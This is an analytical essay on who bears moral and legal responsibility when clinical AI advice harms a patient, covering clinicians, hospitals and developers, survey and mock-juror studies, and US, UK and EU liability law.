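The best argument for holding the doctor responsible for all the harm is that an injured patient who asks what happened should not have to write to a software company, a procurement committee and a regulator, each of which can refer him to the others. His doctor is easy to find, knows his case, and accepted a duty to look after him. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch make the related argument that, because of their expertise and existing obligations to patients, doctors can, and perhaps should, assume responsibility for outcomes caused by AI even when they are not responsible in the traditional sense. They also warn that doctors could become scapegoats.

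The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's work suggests another argument, that someone who delegates a task stays responsible for the result. If a hospital uses software to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatments, it is as responsible for the outcome as if its staff had thrown darts at a weighted board. But as Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) reply in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, this hospital had already decided how to allocate the treatments and delegated only carrying out that decision, while a doctor who consults a diagnostic system is still trying to decide.

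The main objection is that the patient needs someone to answer his questions, but that person need not be the one who deserves the blame. The junior doctor can meet the patient, explain what she did and find out what the company knows. She isn't responsible for the company's choice of training data, just as a receptionist who takes a complaint isn't responsible for what the surgeon did.

Holding the clinician solely responsible could also leave patients worse off. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* points out that a clinician who must answer for errors she cannot detect would be justified in never using the system, because only that would protect her patients and herself. Patients would then lose any benefit it offers. The company would also have little reason to make the system safer than it needs to be to sell.

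### The clinician and the developer share

Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who sets out to influence a patient's treatment should accept a duty of care towards that patient, as a clinician does. This includes developers, because a company that sells a diagnostic system intends to change how doctors treat patients, and would have no product otherwise. In their view, the company must therefore consider what could go wrong, and either reduce each risk or explain why it is too small to need action. If it fails in this duty and a patient suffers as a result, the company is morally responsible along with the clinician.

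They would hold the company responsible as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to find the programmer whose work led to a particular bad recommendation. They also note that clinicians have codes of conduct and can lose their careers at a disciplinary hearing, while software developers face no comparable professional regulation.

Intending to influence treatment supports a duty to patients in general, but a clinician's duty to her own patient goes further. Publishers of medical textbooks also intend to influence treatment. We expect them to check the doses they print, but not to know that a particular reader's patient has weak kidneys. The general duty is still substantial. The treatment for A is risky for everyone with E, so the developer could have checked for that danger once, for all future patients.

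The proposal's main weakness is that it leaves the size of each share unspecified. Smith and colleagues expect the shares to vary from one incident to the next, ideally under criteria that both sides agreed on before anyone used the system, but they don't supply any. They also say much less about hospitals than about developers and clinicians. In the chest-pain case, dividing responsibility between the doctor and the developer would leave out the department whose guideline took away most of the doctor's choice.

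### Everyone volunteers for a part

Lang and colleagues start from a harder case than the junior doctor's. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system more accurate than him classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have kept to his own correct diagnosis.

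Lang and colleagues think the doctor may have failed in some ordinary duties, but that part of the responsibility for this death belongs to nobody. Doctors normally have duties to prevent mistakes, explain their diagnoses, answer for harm and keep errors from recurring. People have a duty only if they can carry it out, and an opaque system makes it unclear whether doctors can still carry out these four. Lang and colleagues divide the four resulting gaps in responsibility between two groups.

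| Gap | What someone should do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when and for whom the system will fail, and prevent the harm | Developers |
| Explanatory | Tell patients how the system reached its output | The hospital and its staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm that has already happened | The hospital and its staff |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error in future | Developers |

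Lang and colleagues propose "shared responsibilization," in which clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily accept responsibility for harm that is not strictly their fault. A radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the family's losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

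Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to explain why people ought to take responsibility for what isn't their fault. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty requires, and normally a person can decline to do it without doing anything wrong. In Cohen's cases, however, the person must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong, although nobody could blame her for the wrong.

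Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong for a hospital or the company that built its opaque AI system to refuse responsibility for harm, because both chose their ignorance. When a hospital adopts such a system, it gives up some insight into the basis of its diagnoses. If it rejects the system, it keeps the errors and biases of unaided doctors. Either choice leaves the hospital ignorant of something, but both it and the company knew this when they chose.

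The best feature of this proposal is that injured patients are owed something even when nobody is to blame. Lang and colleagues recall a New York hospital that sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis, and later required extra checks before discharge. They see the new policy as something the hospital owed to the boy and his family, as well as a protection for future patients.

But it sets too low a standard for developers. Testing which patients a system fails on and correcting known faults are ordinary duties of anyone who sells a medical product. On Lang and colleagues' account, a company that declined to fill these gaps would act wrongly but would not deserve blame. Their argument applies better to the gaps that remain after a company has done all it reasonably can.

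Volunteering doesn't close the explanatory gap either, because a doctor who accepts responsibility for explaining an opaque output still can't explain it. But even without understanding the software, the radiologist could have told the patient, before it was too late, that he and the system disagreed, so that the patient could decide whether to have a biopsy.

### The hospital answers first

The hospital chose the chest-pain system, could have tested it on its own patients, required the junior doctor to use it, and sees more of its errors than any one doctor does. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, note that the same system can perform very differently from place to place, so a developer's results from one hospital may mislead another. They propose that hospitals be broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises. Their proposal is about law, but the reason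 behind it also matters morally, because the hospital is often best placed to prevent the harm.

Sometimes the hospital alone is at fault. Holm and colleagues give the example of one that keeps an obsolete system when a more accurate, affordable one is available. If the old system misses a diagnosis the better one would have made, they attribute the error to the hospital rather than the software.

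One objection is that a hospital may know little more about the system than its doctors do. Price and Cohen partly answer this by making their proposal depend on the hospital having the information it needs to adapt and monitor the system. If a developer keeps that information secret, liability should move to the developer. This seems right, but a small rural hospital might receive all the documents and have nobody who can interpret them. It could test systems jointly with other hospitals, or decline to buy those it cannot check, though declining might leave its patients with worse care.

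"First" in this proposal is best understood to mean that the hospital is the first to respond to the patient. It meets the patient, explains, helps, and then works out with the developer and its own staff who did what. It can do this without being the party most to blame. The patient gets the single point of contact that made the clinician-alone view attractive, and no single employee has to take the blame for everyone's faults.

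### What clinicians think

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. The survey asked about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one, which makes it more autonomous than the chest-pain system. In every scenario, the AI prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient.

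In two scenarios, the AI acted alone and did not report its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with the AI. On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four scenarios.

This is weaker support for shared responsibility than it looks. The average for individuals includes the patient, whom respondents always rated lowest, so the clinician could have scored higher than any of the organisations without changing the overall result. LaRocco and colleagues' chart caption makes an exception for cases that the AI passed to a clinician.

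They also infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when a system is open about its uncertainty. Respondents did rate a clinician who had reviewed the case 0.16 points less responsible if the AI had been highly confident than if it had not. But the scenarios with a review differ from those without one in several ways, since the AI reported its confidence, handed over the case and got the clinician's agreement. Any extra responsibility she received may have been for agreeing. When the AI acted alone, respondents blamed its maker 0.29 points more if the AI had been highly confident.

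Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in the answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of what they would accept than of who is responsible. About two thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting that threshold. One respondent wrote that if the clinician were responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI". Another thought that clinicians who take on liability should be paid for it.

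Other interviews show a similar gap between what clinicians want and what they expect. A GP in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its errors. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor".

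### Five versions of the chest-pain case

The story of the junior doctor doesn't specify whether the system's output was wrong or, if it was, why. How well each proposal works depends on these details.

Suppose the clinician typed a blood result with the decimal point in the wrong place. This version of the case best supports the view that she alone is responsible, since the error began with her. But Holm and colleagues also count bad input as the system's error if the system ought to have detected it. If no living patient could have had the value she typed, the developer should have made the software flag it. If the laboratory's computer could have sent the result directly, the hospital took an avoidable risk by making busy doctors retype it. Everyone mistypes sometimes, so she deserves only mild blame for the slip, even though it did serious harm.

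**Underrepresented patients.** Now suppose the doctor entered everything correctly, but the training data included hardly any men of this patient's age. The developer could have counted them and tested the system on more. If it did neither, it was careless in an ordinary way, and nobody else needs to take on responsibility voluntarily. If it found the weakness and told the hospital, the hospital had to decide whether to use the system for such patients. If the hospital did so and clearly warned the doctor, she had to take the warning into account. Blame here depends on who knew about the weakness and could have acted on it. A sentence deep in a manual doesn't count as a clear warning, because the developer can foresee that few doctors will read it.

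**No known cause.** In the third version, the data were complete, the tests included plenty of similar patients, and nobody can explain the mistake. Even if a rival system got this patient right, that wouldn't show that anyone built this one badly. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer. The two may well miss different patients. Perhaps nobody is to blame, and Lang and colleagues' proposal is most useful here because the patient still needs an apology and practical help.

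One should be slow to treat an error as blameless just because its cause is unknown, though. The cause may be unknown because nobody has looked very hard, and the company that investigated least would then have the most blameless accidents. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* recommends a system for investigating accidents and sharing objective information about them. If independent people ran it, a finding of "no known cause" would be more credible.

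**A plain contradiction.** Suppose instead that her examination revealed a sign that is typical of E and almost never occurs with A, and she followed the advice anyway. She then deserves much of the blame. Smith and colleagues, who defend clinicians in most cases, say it is fair to hold them responsible for following a "glaringly dangerous" recommendation. If the developer was also careless, it is still to blame for that. Anyone judging her should also consider how plain the sign was before anyone knew the patient had E, since contradictions tend to look more obvious afterwards.

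The hardest case is the one in which the 76% estimate was correct. In a made-up example, 1,000 patients get this same output. Of these, 760 have A and, if the last 11 per cent is evenly split, about 14 have E. The treatment saves 1 in 20 patients with A, which is 38 people, and kills half of those with E, which is 7. If the only choice is to treat all of them or none, treating them is clearly right, and the 7 deaths are nobody's fault.

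But suppose a quick test could identify E, and that 3 of the 38 people saved by immediate treatment would die waiting for the result. Testing first would then save 35 people and kill none, compared with a net gain of 31 lives from treating at once. A system that recommended immediate treatment would give bad advice even though all its percentages were correct. The fault would lie with whoever wrote the rule that turns probabilities into recommendations, with a hospital that adopted the rule without asking about the test, and perhaps with the doctor, if a careful junior doctor would have thought of testing.

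Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system could predict the results of each option, rather than recommend a treatment, and leave the clinician and patient to discuss them. If the screen had compared treating at once with testing first, the junior doctor would have had a real decision to make, and it would be fairer to hold her responsible for it.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

In most of these versions several parties share responsibility, which raises the worry that each will leave it to the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* proposes "collective responsibility" among everyone involved to stop liability becoming diffuse. On its own, the phrase could easily make the problem worse, because it doesn't specify what each party has to do.

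Blame for past harm is a separate question from which duties to assign in advance. One person's blame does not shrink because others share it. If two nurses must each check a dose and both skip the check, each has made the same omission she would have made working alone, so her colleague's failure does not halve her blame. The cost of the patient's care, by contrast, is a fixed sum, so if one party pays more of it, the others pay less. People who say that shared responsibility is weak responsibility may be assuming that blame is divided in the same way.

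Duties do get lost among many people, and the remedy is to assign each one to a named party that can carry it out. The table shows one way to do this. It draws partly on the four proposals, though none of them contains this exact list.

| Party | Before use | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system on each group of likely patients; check each recommended treatment against the other possible diagnoses; share the results | Query impossible values; announce updates | Investigate the error and correct the system |
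| Hospital | Test the system on its own patients; decide who may use it and for whom | Give staff time to check and freedom to disagree; collect reports of errors | Give the patient one named contact; arrange care; report to the developer |
| Clinician | Learn the system's known weaknesses | Examine the patient; enter accurate data; act on signs of fault; tell the patient about serious doubts | Tell the patient what happened; report the error |

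The hospital should also hold any duty that nobody has assigned, because it deals with both the developer and the clinician and can refuse to use the system until they settle who holds that duty. Delay in settling responsibility harms clinicians as well as patients. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist says that legal uncertainty about who is liable makes every AI-assisted decision "feel like standing on sand".

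In the chest-pain case, each party may have relied on another to check the treatment for A against the other conditions. The developer may have assumed that doctors would check, the hospital may have assumed that the developer already had, and the junior doctor may have assumed that neither would have given her the system without this check. If the developer had been explicitly assigned this duty, the hospital could have demanded to see the result before buying the system, and the doctor might have seen a warning about E beside the recommendation.

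## How does the law treat a clinician who could not check the system?

Liability doesn't require moral blame, so the junior doctor in the chest-pain case could lose in court even if she did nothing blameworthy. She could also win even though her patient was seriously injured, because in England he would have to prove that her care fell below the legal standard and that this caused his injury.

### The standard of care

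Two cases define that standard, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether these precautions were necessary, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) concerned a child who died after doctors failed to put a breathing tube in his airway. In that case, the House of Lords added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an illogical practice just by showing that other doctors follow it.

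Neither test requires a clinician to understand how her equipment works. If she followed advice she could not check, she needs evidence that responsible doctors would rely on this system for this kind of patient, and that they have good reason to. The junior doctor could point to her department's guideline and the system's test results. Her position would be stronger if NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed the system. Berz thinks relying on an endorsed system is normally reasonable, unless the clinician uses it on patients it was not meant for or ignores clinical evidence that it is wrong. If a mistake could be grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, the clinician may also have a duty to investigate further. That could count against the junior doctor, because the treatment for A was so dangerous for people with E.

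Her inexperience would not help her much. Holm and colleagues say that, on ordinary principles, she was negligent if a specialist in emergency medicine would have made the right decision. But they also think most clinicians who rely too heavily on a system better than themselves are not negligent. The two claims are compatible if the specialist would have relied on the system too. They point out that as systems improve, fewer patients should be harmed, but those who are will find it harder to get compensation, because a reasonable doctor would have followed the same advice.

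A doctor may reject advice from a system that turns out to be right. Berz argues that a doctor does not have to follow a system just because it is more accurate on average. She thinks a doctor should have to justify rejecting its advice only if the system is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor can defend the decision by citing something specific about the patient or a known weakness of the system, but not a vague feeling of unease.

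Berz argues that the patient would have to show that the system was better than this particular doctor, not just better than the average one. This is hard to reconcile with her own account of the law, in which courts hold all doctors to a common standard. A weak diagnostician has more reason than most to defer to a good system, and he should not escape liability just because nobody has measured his accuracy. Her better argument is that high average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority of patients.

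Oddly, her three conditions also mean that opacity helps a doctor who rejects the advice, because doctors have no duty to follow what they cannot question, but may add to the duties of a doctor who follows it. Extra duties are reasonable when further tests are quick and safe, but they give less guidance in an emergency, when waiting is also dangerous. And if a heat map is enough to meet the third condition, a hospital could meet it with an explanation that doesn't show what the output depended on.

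English doctors must also tell patients about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks this could include a system's known weakness for patients like the one being treated, but probably not the mere fact that nobody has tested it on such patients. A hospital that tested its system thoroughly would then have more to disclose than one that did not. The law can correct this incentive not to test only if courts are also willing to call the failure to test negligent.

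Missing records can also hurt the hospital's case. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to do the same over a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks courts could apply this principle to AI. If a hospital should have recorded what the system recommended and how the doctor weighed it, but did not, a court might resolve some of the doubt in the patient's favour.

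### What courts have decided so far

As of late 2026, no court appears to have given a final judgment on whether a clinician was negligent to follow or reject advice from an opaque AI system. In *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*, a January 2026 note for insurers, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns that clinicians could face criticism for using AI or for avoiding it. The firm finds no clear line of responsibility between healthcare providers, developers and regulators.

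*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, not all of them medical. The decision closest to the chest-pain case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Physicians used a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves. But it dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement left final decisions to physicians.

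In letting the claim go to trial, the court did not find the physicians negligent, and they could have weighed the family history without understanding the software. So the case does not settle how the law treats a clinician who had no way to detect the error. It does show that a contract making the user responsible can protect the developer against a patient who never signed it. Hospitals can negotiate different terms. Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market, with many developers competing for contracts, and suggest that hospitals ask developers to pay for errors in the output while hospitals pay for misuse and poor deployment.

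### How mock jurors judge

US juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

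Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at German university hospitals. The physicians stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint and rely on heavily. A higher rating means participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

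| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

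In the first experiment, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. These mock jurors therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had given the standard dose. In the later US sample, the two effects were much smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29. German adults gave the AI's agreement very little weight when the dose was nonstandard. German physicians gave their lowest rating to the doctor who chose the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, but there were few physicians in the sample and several of the differences could be due to chance.

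These results ease the worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks" whenever they follow a machine. But real jurors hear expert witnesses, discuss the case with each other, and reach a verdict rather than give a rating. The story doesn't focus on whether the doctor could check the advice. Participants may have treated agreement with the AI as a sign of careful practice without asking whether she had any way to detect an error.

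Bernstein and colleagues tested what radiologists risk when they disagree with an AI system. They gave 1,334 US adults a story about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. According to *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist if the AI had found the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% if it had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

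Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI. But when the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to about a third once they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that contain an abnormality. Perhaps they reasoned that an abnormality missed by a system that seldom misses anything must have been hard to see.

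A jury hears about the case in which a radiologist disagreed with the system and the outcome was bad, but not about the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed that month, each of which might have led to an unnecessary biopsy. This gives radiologists one more reason to agree with the system against their own judgement.

They may also change how they work in order to look careful. In the follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants acting as jurors read about a similar case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when he or she reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist reviewed it twice. A second reading may well help real patients, but in this case the radiologist missed the abnormality either way, and only the jurors' opinion changed. It is also unknown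 whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

### Inspection as a legal dividing line

US device law does ask whether a clinician can check the software. Since 2016, Congress has exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a raw ECG trace.
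2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The chest-pain system would probably not qualify. If it reads the ECG trace directly, it fails the first condition. If the doctor types in her own reading, it could meet the first three conditions but seems to fail the fourth, because it gives her only percentages and a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would then regulate it as a device. A similar program that listed the findings and guidelines behind its advice might need no FDA review.

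The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the new version distinguishes more clearly between software that is a device and software that is not, and it treats autonomous agents as regulated devices. The agency also said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. A clinician who sees a single option has less to compare it with, so more depends on whether she can review its basis.

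The exemption substitutes the clinician's own inspection for government review. That is sensible if she can follow how the software actually got from the patient's data to the recommendation, as she can with a short set of written rules, but riskier if she is reading a plausible justification written by a language model. The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let her do, so a developer can argue that the software meets it without testing whether clinicians catch its errors.

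A product's exemption from FDA review could affect how an injury case is argued in court, though it does not determine who pays. If the company avoids review on the ground that clinicians can check the product, the patient's lawyer can ask why this clinician did not. If the clinician shows that no clinician could have checked it in the time available, her defence also casts doubt on the exemption.

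### Suing the maker

Under the tool model, the maker is responsible for defects, but US patients often find it hard to hold software companies liable. Mello and Guha write that courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. In most states, the patient must also show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. Patients must show not only that the software made an error but also how and why, which is difficult if the system is opaque. For some FDA-reviewed devices, federal law prevents patients from bringing injury claims in state courts.

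Patients have more success in court when they can point to a specific fault. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a drug-management program's confusing interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The court upheld the claim. People can understand what is wrong with a misleading screen without looking inside a model.

The learned-intermediary rule can also protect the maker. Under this rule, which US courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, a company that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. The doctor can then combine the warning with what she knows about her patient. If the company warns that a drug harms people with kidney disease, she can test the patient's kidneys before prescribing it. She has no comparable check to run if the warning is only that an AI system "may make mistakes." If courts apply the rule to medical AI, they should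 ask whether the warning would have helped a doctor protect this kind of patient. A warning that the treatment was dangerous for people with E would have done so.

In the United Kingdom, a patient can bring a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Holm and colleagues list several obstacles to such a claim. Courts may decide that software alone is not a product. The maker can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. And if the system's errors follow no pattern and are no more frequent than those of competing systems, one wrong diagnosis does not make it defective.

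### The new EU directive

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The most important rule for opaque systems applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if the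 patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Two further rules limit the effect of the terms of use that make the clinician responsible for everything. The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't pay him less because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. If the system was defective and the junior doctor was also careless, the injured person could still recover all his damages from the company, which might then seek a contribution from the hospital.

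The directive would not have guaranteed him compensation, though. The system may not have been defective if its percentages were accurate and E was an unlikely diagnosis. He would have a better case if the system recommended a treatment without taking account of a known danger to people with another condition on its list. A company can still rely on the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, unless a country has removed that defence.

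Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there may have to use the old rules, because a person normally can't rely directly on a directive when suing a private company. In every member state, the old rules will continue to cover products already on the market before 9 December 2026.

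### A duty to make oversight possible

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims against AI users easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Berz notes that the proposal's drafters saw no special difficulty in cases where a clinician acts on AI advice. She disagrees, because clinicians cannot be expected to detect spurious patterns in a system they cannot interpret.

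The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets oversight rules that apply before anyone is harmed. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide not to use it. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

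A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The duties support a fairly demanding form of the tool model, because they require developers and hospitals to enable the clinician to oversee the system before anyone relies on her to do so. But the experiments on wrong advice found that even a well-trained clinician who knows about automation bias can miss errors. A developer could give her a stop button, a manual and an explanation of every output without showing that she can tell when to stop the system.

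The Act does not give an injured patient a right to damages, but Berz points out that some national laws allow them when someone breaks a rule meant to protect people like the claimant. The patient could also use the logs to help show what the system recommended and what the doctor did next.

### When no clinician reviews the output

Chin, Blake and Rizzi, in *Civil Liability for AI Clinical Tools in Western Australia*, contrast two views of medical AI. On the first, it is an adjunct to the clinician, which implies that the clinician is responsible for any harm. They cite Megan Prictor's conclusion that Australian law largely has this effect, because legal risk still centres on the clinician's duty to catch flawed recommendations. On the second, the patient has a direct relationship with the system, because it processes the patient's data even if a clinician passes on the result. That may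 be a reason to extend liability to the system's makers and suppliers.

The second view fits best when no clinician reviews the output. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient is referred to a specialist. Its developer has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and taken out malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a similar principle that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures.

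This arrangement makes each party liable for what it controls. A family doctor who can't interpret an image of the retina can't usefully overrule the software's result. The clinic can still be liable for its own mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or ignoring a referral. The developer accepts more liability than it would if the software were treated as a tool, because it answers for wrong diagnoses as a doctor would, as well as for product defects. It can do this partly because the task is narrow. The developer knows what kind of image the system will receive and what question the system has to answer, so it can estimate how often the system will be wrong.

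Utah is testing a broader use in a pilot with Doctronic. LaRocco and colleagues report that the system handles renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can issue them without individual review. Doctronic has said it has malpractice insurance for the system. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would go further and let an authorised AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs.

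Clinicians are wary of both ideas. In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval for patients with no complex conditions. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs. Prescribers have a professional interest in keeping this work, but they also know what can go wrong with a routine renewal. For example, a patient may have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, and a system that works only from old records would miss it.

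If such a renewal injures a patient, a court could ask whether a competent prescriber would have renewed the drug given the same information. It could hold the company to that standard because the company offered to do the prescriber's job. Holm and colleagues think that negligence makes little sense for software, since it cannot be inattentive and doesn't reason as a doctor does, but this test doesn't require the court to treat the software as a negligent person. Some people suggest making the AI system a legal person whom patients can sue. As Holm and colleagues point out, it would have no money, so its developer or owner would have to insure it. Patients would gain little that they couldn't get by suing the company.

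### Proposals for reform

Berz's own proposal keeps the tool model but no longer expects clinicians to evaluate a system's design. Bodies such as NICE would decide which systems clinicians may reasonably rely on, and for which patients. Developers would have to disclose what data they used and where the system performs poorly. Clinicians would then answer only for how they used the system with a particular patient. This would have helped the junior doctor, who had no way to assess the chest-pain system herself. But NICE can evaluate only so many systems, and developers may update them faster than it can retest them. NICE could also endorse a system by mistake, and then every doctor who relied on the endorsement might have a good defence, leaving injured patients with weak claims.

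Common enterprise liability would help those patients by treating everyone who supplies and uses the system as one enterprise. The legal scholar David Vladeck proposed this in 2014 for the companies behind self-driving cars. In medicine, the developer and the hospital could be jointly liable for an injury the system caused, without the patient having to show which of them was at fault. They would then divide the cost according to their contract. For the patient's claim, this rule abandons the tool model's division between the user's mistakes and the maker's defects. It also gives both organisations a reason to share information about errors, since each may have to pay for injuries caused by errors that only the other knew about.

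In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that strict enterprise liability misunderstands the purpose of tort law, the law of negligence and other civil wrongs. On the civil recourse theory, tort law exists to let the victim of a wrong hold the wrongdoer to account. If nobody breached a duty to the patient, nobody wronged him, and he has no tort claim however badly he is hurt.

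This is a good reason not to call a hospital a wrongdoer just because it can afford to pay. It is a weaker reason to reject the rule itself. Courts have long imposed strict liability for some activities, such as keeping dangerous animals, and a legislature could create a duty to compensate people harmed by an opaque system. Sie would have to show that this duty is unjust, not only that it fits badly with one theory of tort. A different objection is that joint liability could drive small developers out of the market or make hospitals avoid systems that would help patients on average.

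Sie also wants injured patients to get compensation, but from a no-fault programme modelled on the one for vaccine injuries in the United States. The vaccine programme has a table of recognised injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. A patient whose injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Wrong AI advice can lead to almost any harm that medicine can cause, so it has no characteristic injuries to list in a table. A programme for AI would probably have to examine more cases individually.

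Holm and colleagues propose a broader no-fault scheme, in which compensation would depend only on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. Nobody would have to find out why the system made the error, or whether another doctor would have followed the advice. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for personal injuries since 1974. Patients there can't sue for damages. Instead, the Accident Compensation Corporation pays for a treatment injury if it was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's health at the time. The money comes from a levy on earners and from general taxation. From 1992, patients had to show a medical error, but the government dropped this requirement in 2005. More patients now get compensation, and the scheme costs more.

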